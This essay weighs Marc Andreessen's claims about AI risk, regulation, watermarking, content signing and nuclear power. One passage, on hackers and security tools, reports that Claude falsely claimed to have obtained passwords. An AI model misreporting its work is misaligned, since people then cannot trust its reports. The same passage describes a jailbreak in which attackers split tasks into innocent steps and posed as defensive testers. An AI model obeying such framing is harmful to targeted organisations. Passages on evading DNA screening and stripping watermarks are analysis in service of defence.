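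Andreessen remains an optimist. In a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), he argues that both utopians and doomers expect change to come too fast because they underestimate how messy a world of eight billion people is. Unlike his argument about a category error, this claim about speed can be tested against evidence. The following month he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that AI's long-term impact would be overwhelmingly positive, according to the summary of Andreessen and Rogan (2026), *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America*. CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)*, a June 2026 podcast from a Washington think tank, introduces him in a new role, as a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

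### Misuse and the law

Misuse is the danger Andreessen concedes, and he relies first on existing criminal law to address it. Hacking the Pentagon, robbing a bank and building a bioweapon are already crimes, and he wrote that he knew of no proposed bad use of AI that was legal. He overlooked at least one, because no federal criminal law in the United States then specifically covered sexual deepfakes of adults made without their consent. Congress made publishing them a crime in the Take It Down Act of 2025. This fits his own recommendation that governments ban any new bad use once somebody identifies it.

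Criminal law works poorly against a foreign intelligence service or a terrorist who expects to die. Andreessen accepts that prevention has to come first, and his main remedy is to use AI to build defences. He told Huberman that whenever people think of a way to misuse AI, they should think of a countermeasure that AI could help build. He added that the countermeasures would be worth having anyway, since pathogens and hackers were a problem before AI. This is a good argument that doesn't depend on his other claims, but it doesn't establish that the defences will be ready in time.

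### Vaccines and DNA screening

For biology, Andreessen wanted a permanent version of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines, and AI-designed vaccines against "every possible form of pathogen". The history of the COVID-19 vaccines suggests that AI would help with only part of the work. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design in January 2020, within days of the virus's genetic sequence being published, but American regulators did not authorise the vaccine until December. Testing and manufacturing took most of that time. AI may shorten some of this work, but people still have to receive a vaccine before anyone can learn whether it protects them. Government support has not been permanent. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, the type Moderna makes.

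A recent case shows AI helping both attackers and defenders. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous toxin or virus. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in the journal Science that AI protein-design tools could redesign known toxins so that the software often failed to recognise the DNA for them. The team did this on computers and made none of the proteins. It confidentially warned the software's makers, who improved their products before the paper appeared. The updated software caught about 97 percent of the variants most likely to work as toxins.

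Andreessen could fairly claim this as a success, since defenders found the hole first and largely closed it. But the remaining 3 percent matters more here than in a spam filter, because one dangerous order could be enough. Screening also protects nobody if the supplier doesn't use it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of harmful activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

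### Hackers and security tools

Andreessen imagined "a whole new kind of security suite" that would use AI to protect a person's data and money from attacks. But attackers have since used AI too. In November 2025, Anthropic said it had thwarted what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI, as Smith (2025) reported in Fortune. Anthropic attributed the attack to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude against about 30 organisations. The hackers split the work into innocent-looking steps and told Claude it was helping a security firm with defensive tests. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work.

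"Thwarted" overstates the outcome, because Anthropic itself acknowledges that the hackers got into a small number of their targets. The defence still had some value, in that Anthropic noticed the activity, banned the accounts and used Claude to analyse the evidence. Claude had also hampered the attackers by claiming to have obtained working passwords when it had not.

Anthropic could do this because the hackers were using a model on its servers, where it could watch them. Nobody can watch attackers this way when they download a model and run it on their own machines. Their targets then depend on finding and repairing flaws first. Defenders have an advantage in this because they can check their own code with AI before they release it. However, each repair has to reach every machine that runs the software, and an attacker needs only one that its owner has not updated. Well-run companies are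 therefore likely to keep pace with attackers sooner than small hospitals with old computers.

### Filters that people program themselves

To deal with disinformation, hate speech and deepfakes, Andreessen proposed that everyone have an AI assistant that filters the internet according to their preferences. One user might ask to see everything, another might exclude people he dislikes, and a parent might block whatever is unsuitable for an eight-year-old. He expected such filters to be more honest than the warning labels on social media. Huberman said he always clicks on posts labelled as misinformation to see what they contain.

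Personal filters would avoid the central censorship Andreessen fears, and they suit content a user doesn't want to see. But they do little for the victim of a deepfake, who needs other people not to see it or not to believe it. Andreessen also wanted the filter to work out "whether it's really me or whether it's a made-up thing", although he had said earlier that the days of telling real from fake were over. If those days are over, the filter would need some proof of origin to check, which his registry is meant to supply.

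### How a registry of signed content would work

The registry would use public key cryptography, a standard method of securing information online. For Huberman it would work like this:

1. His software generates two linked numbers, a private key that he keeps secret and a public key that anyone may see.
2. He publishes the public key somewhere his audience already trusts. Andreessen suggested the About page of his YouTube channel.
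3. When he releases an episode, his software computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It combines the hash with the private key to produce a signature, which he submits to the registry.
4. A viewer with a suspicious video submits it to the registry, which looks for a matching entry and checks the signature against the public key.

The method depends on a private key, which Andreessen did not mention. Only the key's holder can produce a signature, which anyone can then check with the public key.

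He was unsure who should run the registry. He thought a government version would be a "Ministry of Truth". A company could run it as credit bureaus run their files, but it would become every hacker's main target, and its own employees could tamper with the records. His third option was a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain so that no single operator can quietly change it. A hacked company would do less damage if people kept their own private keys, because an intruder could delete entries or swap one public key for another but could not forge a signature that matches the original key. A blockchain makes old entries hard to alter, but it doesn't show whether the person who made an entry had stolen the key.

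Huberman pointed out that people could use such a system to disown things they really had said. Andreessen agreed and then explained the technology, which does not solve this problem. A signature shows that the holder of a key approved a file, but not that the contents are true. A missing signature does not show that a video is fake, since a politician caught taking a bribe on camera would not sign the recording. A genuine clip can also fail a signature check, because cropping or compressing a video changes its hash.

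The closest working system is Content Credentials, from an industry coalition whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera or editing program attaches a signed history to the file itself, rather than recording it in a central registry. In 2025 a photographer found a way to make a Nikon camera sign a picture it had not taken, and Nikon suspended the service and revoked its certificates. The labels also tend to disappear when files are shared. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms, and only YouTube gave users any sign that it was not real.

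### Whether anyone can watermark AI text

Unlike signing, which marks genuine content, watermarking marks what a machine produced. Andreessen said watermarking AI text was impossible for an obvious reason: the text reads as if a person wrote it, and ChatGPT can imitate a 15-year-old or a non-native speaker on request. He told Huberman about a student whose essay was attributed to AI by a detection tool, even though a parent had watched him write it.

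That is a sound objection to tools that guess from style. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in July 2023 because it was too inaccurate. But a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that the developer adds while the model is writing, so detecting it doesn't depend on style. Researchers at the University of Maryland published a way to add one in January 2023, months before the interview.

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time, and usually has several good candidates. In one version of the Maryland method, a secret key and the previous word determine a random division of the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half. The model favours green words, and the division changes at every step, so readers notice nothing. Anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green words. In a text of T words, an ordinary writer would use about T/2 green words, with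 a standard deviation of √T/2. For 200 words, that is about 100 green words, give or take 7. A count of 140 is more than five standard deviations above the average and would occur by chance less than once in a hundred million texts.

Google DeepMind watermarks text from its Gemini chatbot with a related system, SynthID-Text. In a 2024 paper in Nature, the company's researchers compared nearly 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked responses and found that users rated the two kinds about equally.

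Andreessen is closer to the truth about people who try to evade detection. The watermark is weak in short passages and in factual answers that allow little choice of words, and thorough rewriting or translation can remove it. He described one such attack, a tool that students use to shuffle the words of an AI essay. In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Zhang and colleagues proved that, under assumptions they consider natural, a determined attacker can strip any watermark without ruining the text. Someone who runs a downloaded model can also skip the watermarking step. A teacher who finds Google's watermark in a long essay therefore has strong evidence that Gemini wrote much of it, but an essay without a watermark could have come from the student, another company's chatbot, or Gemini with the help of a paraphrasing tool.

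## Nuclear power, moral panics and the warning about regulation

Andreessen wants developers to press ahead with AI and build defences as they go. He opposes requiring them to prove in advance that a system is harmless. In the interview he calls this requirement the precautionary principle and argues that it has already done enormous damage to nuclear power.

Andreessen said the German Greens invented the precautionary principle in the 1970s to stop nuclear reactors. By his account, they asked builders to prove that a plant would never melt down, which no engineer can do, and much of the world gave up unlimited, carbon-free energy. Countries turned to wind and solar power, and burned coal when the wind dropped or the sun set. He said the principle had therefore caused "a massive spike in use of coal", and that people in Washington now wanted to apply it to AI.

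### What happened to nuclear power

The principle is West German, but the Greens did not invent it. A coalition of Social Democrats and Free Democrats, worried about air pollution, brought it into environmental policy in the early 1970s and wrote it into a clean-air law in 1974. The same coalition was planning a large expansion of nuclear power. The Greens founded their national party only in January 1980, though many of them came from the anti-nuclear protests of the 1970s.

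In 1978 West Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a reactor at Kalkar and held that demanding absolute safety would rule out almost any licence, so citizens had to accept some remaining risk. The best-known international version of the precautionary principle, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, is also weaker than Andreessen's. It holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage. The idea that inventors should show their products are safe is older than he thinks. The United States has required this of drug makers since 1938, after a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people.

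His account of American history needs more correction. He said President Nixon launched Project Independence in 1971 to build 1,000 nuclear plants by 1980 and free the country from carbon. Nixon announced it in November 1973, in response to the Arab oil embargo, and aimed for the country to meet its own energy needs by 1980. He wanted faster licensing of reactors, but he also wanted power stations to switch from oil to coal. The figure of 1,000 resembles a forecast for the year 2000 by the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

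Andreessen blamed Nixon for creating the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which he said blocked new plants for 40 years. Nixon had proposed something similar, but Congress created the commission in October 1974, after he resigned, and Gerald Ford signed the law. Congress wanted to separate the regulators of nuclear power from its promoters to end a conflict of interest similar to the regulatory capture that Andreessen condemns elsewhere.

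The commission authorised no new power reactors between 1978 and 2012, but for most of that time no utility asked it to. Demand for electricity had slowed, interest rates were high and construction costs had risen sharply. Utilities were already cancelling orders before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and the stricter rules that followed raised costs further. Regulation was therefore one of several causes of the gap in approvals. Even with approval, the two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia took seven years longer than planned and cost more than twice the original estimate. The first began commercial operation five weeks before Huberman released the interview.

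Andreessen also said California had just shut down "the big plant", but Diablo Canyon, the state's last nuclear plant, was still running. A year earlier, the legislature had voted to let it operate until 2030. The San Onofre plant had closed in 2013, after its new steam generators proved faulty. He was right that Germany had just closed its last reactors.

The evidence on coal supports him more than these errors suggest. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that Germany had replaced its lost nuclear power mainly with coal power and imports, and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. This doesn't mean coal use rose overall. German coal power fell sharply in 2023 despite the final reactor closures, and coal's share of US electricity fell from about half in 2005 to about a sixth in 2023, largely because gas was cheap. But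 Germany could have burned less coal if it had kept its reactors.

The analogy still holds after these corrections, but less strongly. A government that looks only at the dangers of a new technology can miss the harm done by whatever people use instead, and regulators who delay a medical AI could make the same mistake. However, by the time Germany closed its reactors, decades of operation had shown that nuclear power killed far fewer people per unit of electricity than coal. Nobody has a comparable record for an AI system that a company finished training last month. The nuclear case supports revising rules as evidence comes in, rather than having no rules until something goes wrong.

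Andreessen gave nuclear power "not a chance" of a political revival and advised listeners, half in jest, to invest in coal. Political support has since grown. In December 2023 more than 20 countries pledged to work towards tripling the world's nuclear capacity by 2050. In 2024 Microsoft, which needs large amounts of electricity for its data centres, agreed to buy the output of a Three Mile Island reactor that its owner plans to restart. In 2025 President Trump ordered faster licensing and set a goal of quadrupling American nuclear capacity by 2050. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) lists Andreessen beside Jacob DeWitte, who runs a company that develops small reactors. However, building plants takes much longer than changing policy, and most of the promised plants have not been built.

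### Morison's three stages

Andreessen considers the fear of nuclear power part of a pattern, which he takes from *Men, Machines, and Modern Times* (1966) by Elting Morison, a historian at MIT. In this pattern, people first ignore a new technology. Then they give reasons why it cannot work, and when those reasons fail, they call it evil and attack the people building it. Andreessen told Huberman that AI had moved through these stages unusually fast, because it had failed for 80 years and then suddenly worked. He also takes from Morison the idea that people resist a new technology to protect their status.

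Morison's own example was naval gunnery. Around 1900 an American officer, William Sims, learned a British method of keeping a gun on its target while the ship rolled. American gunnery was so poor that in one exercise five ships fired at a hulk for a total of 25 minutes and hit it twice. Officials in Washington ignored Sims's reports, then argued that the method was impossible, then insulted him. He finally wrote to President Theodore Roosevelt, who put him in charge of target practice, and accuracy improved greatly.

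The navy could settle that argument by counting hits. The insults had no bearing on whether Sims's method worked. Andreessen's other examples are mostly fears that now look silly, and anyone who collects only such fears will conclude that fear is always foolish. He mentions "bicycle face", a supposed medical condition in which the strain of cycling froze a woman's features. He also mentions a Pennsylvania law that made drivers take their cars apart and hide the pieces when a horse approached, though in the usual version of the story the governor vetoed the bill.

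Leaded petrol is a counterexample. In 1924 workers making the lead additive died of poisoning, and public health experts warned against putting it in every car. A government committee found no good grounds for a ban, and most countries went on using leaded petrol for at least half a century. Andreessen's essay says intelligence makes life better, and leaded petrol damaged children's brains and lowered their intelligence.

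In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers attacked the theory. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica, and the ozone layer is now slowly recovering. In this case the ridicule came from people defending a profitable technology, and the United States was right to act before the evidence was complete.

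Andreessen concedes in the a16z essay that many new technologies have had bad outcomes and that a moral panic can inflate "a legitimate concern". Morison's theory can therefore help explain why arguments about AI become so bitter, but it can't show which side is correct.

### What the public thinks

The claim that only elites were alarmed was already wrong when Andreessen made it. The Pew Research Center surveyed Americans about a month before the interview came out and found that 52 percent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Only 10 percent were more excited than concerned, and nine in ten had heard at least a little about AI. In a Pew study published in 2025, 56 percent of AI experts but only 17 percent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years.

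He had a point about how strongly people felt. Few Americans in 2023 would have put AI among the country's most important problems, and telling a pollster you are worried takes little effort. By 2026 many people were acting on their objections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), a report by a group that wants tighter limits on political money, cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. In November voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Opponents in the Gallup poll mostly cited the environment and their quality of life, so these results are weaker evidence of fear of the technology itself. But they show that AI has become an ordinary political issue for people outside universities and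 newspapers.

### The warning about a cartel

Andreessen told Huberman that some people in Washington were telling "a very effective story" to get AI outlawed or limited to a few big companies, an outcome he called potentially disastrous. He had already complained about a similar system, in which existing universities control the accreditation of new ones. He exaggerated when he said that no new university ever gets accredited, since Minerva University, which began as a venture-backed startup, was accredited in 2021. But a new university does have to satisfy an accreditor in which its established rivals have a large say.

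The terms "regulatory capture", "Baptists" and "bootleggers" come from Andreessen's June essay and do not appear in the Huberman Lab transcript. Regulatory capture means that rules or regulators come to serve the established firms they were meant to restrain. The economist Bruce Yandle introduced the Baptists and bootleggers in 1983 to explain bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell alcohol illegally while the shops were shut. Andreessen sets the story during Prohibition. In AI, he writes, the Baptists sincerely fear the technology, while the bootleggers are companies that would profit from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" (quoted in Fudzilla, 2023).

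On another podcast that summer he explained how the cartel would work. A company would need "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people" to enter the business, Fortune (2023) reported, and a startup cannot afford them. His plan at the end of the essay, according to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, is to let big companies and startups alike build AI as fast as they can, without government protection from competition, and to let open-source AI spread freely. (Developers of open-source AI publish their models for others to use and modify.)

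Andreessen had a real example to worry about. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the Senate to consider licences for the most capable AI models. Altman also said the rules should not burden small companies, but a licence that only a few firms can obtain would protect those firms whatever their motives.

The essay's historical example is weaker. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act to restrain the big banks, and Andreessen argues that the banks took over the reform and grew much larger. They did grow, but some of the biggest mergers took place during the crisis, before the law existed. McCune (2025), a16z's head of government affairs, adds in the essay *The Precautionary Empire* that more than a thousand community banks have closed since the act. The number of American banks had been falling since the 1980s, so the new rules can account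 for only part of that loss.

### Who supported the rules

If Andreessen's theory is right, the largest AI companies should have supported strict laws. One test was SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta and a16z opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and then wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Elon Musk, who owned an AI company, supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

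McCune is wrong that the bill banned open source. He also says it passed almost unanimously, but about a quarter of the votes in the state Assembly were against it. His better point is that some versions would have covered smaller companies too, because the cost threshold was added later. Startups also build on open models from large companies, which might have stopped releasing them for fear of lawsuits. So big firms could have opposed a law that would still have hurt small ones. But that harm would have been unintended, whereas Andreessen had predicted a deliberate campaign by the big firms.

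Andreessen predicted worse for Europe, telling Huberman that the EU was "moving to try to outlaw AI". The AI Act, which took effect in stages from August 2024, bans only a short list of uses, such as government social scoring, and puts duties on high-risk systems and on the makers of general-purpose models. Large American companies lobbied to soften it, and so did the French startup Mistral, with help from the French government. In December 2023, as negotiators were settling the text, a16z led a large investment in Mistral. A year and a half later, Mistral asked the EU to pause parts of the law, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems.

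Research on AI policy also describes a form of regulatory capture that Andreessen's story leaves out, in which companies profit because a rule never passes. In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how companies influence it. The experts worried mostly that industry would obtain weak regulation or none, chiefly by setting the agenda and supplying policymakers with information. Seventeen interviews cannot measure how often this happens.

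The fight over state laws fits that description better than Andreessen's. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Supporters included a16z and, reportedly, lobbyists for Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, while Anthropic's chief executive argued against it. The Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an order cannot cancel those laws by itself. The morning after the 2026 election, White (2026) still wrote in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that the new Congress would decide how, or whether, to regulate the industry.

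Anthropic is the best current candidate for the bootlegger. It is worth close to $1 trillion, according to the Campaign Legal Center, and funds a campaign for stronger safeguards. Trump's adviser David Sacks accused it in 2025 of using fear to capture regulators. But SB 53, the California law Anthropic endorsed that year, puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so those duties fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals and largely spare startups.

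### a16z's money and its "little tech" reply

a16z now takes part in this fight on a large scale. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, as Stan reports. An earlier article, Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes the spending as an effort to block state rules and punish the lawmakers who propose them.

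The main target was Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in a Democratic primary for Congress, and Public First, the rival network that Anthropic backs, spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, its most on any competitive race, supporting a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". She lost in November.

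Much of the network's other spending went to safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains that the cryptocurrency industry also gives small sums to candidates who are sure to win, because this rewards friendly politicians and improves the success rate a super PAC can advertise. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that AI super PACs were changing tactics before the vote because of a backlash in both parties. Spending on this scale bought less than Andreessen's maxim that the bootleggers always win would suggest.

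He also has access that no election can quickly take away. In March 2026 Trump appointed him to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, alongside Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) reports that almost all of the first 13 members were current or former chief executives of big technology companies, and that university scientists were nearly absent. The council only gives advice, but if a president who favoured strict rules had filled it with paid AI safety researchers, Andreessen would surely have called that capture.

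a16z is not a bootlegger by Yandle's definition, because a bootlegger profits from a restriction and a16z mostly wants fewer restrictions. But Andreessen discounts what AI safety researchers say because they are paid, and the same reasoning applies to his own firm's advice.

McCune replies that a16z speaks for "little tech", the startups that have no lobbyists of their own. He argues that a five-person company should not have to meet standards designed for a trillion-dollar one, and that governments should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than its development. This is a reasonable answer, and he is right that lawyers cost a small firm proportionally more. But a16z opposed SB 1047 even after the bill had a $100 million threshold. a16z also has allies at large companies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is among Leading the Future's largest donors, and Andreessen joined the board of Meta,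 then called Facebook, in 2008.

One of McCune's examples in favour of national rules works against him. He writes that a patchwork of state and federal regulations held back early aviation until Congress centralised them in 1938. That law created a board that decided which airlines could fly which routes, and over the next 40 years it admitted no new major carriers. Economists still teach the board as a classic case of regulatory capture. The light rulebook that a16z wants would not give anyone such power at first, but if the largest companies later captured federal regulation, startups would have no other government to turn to.
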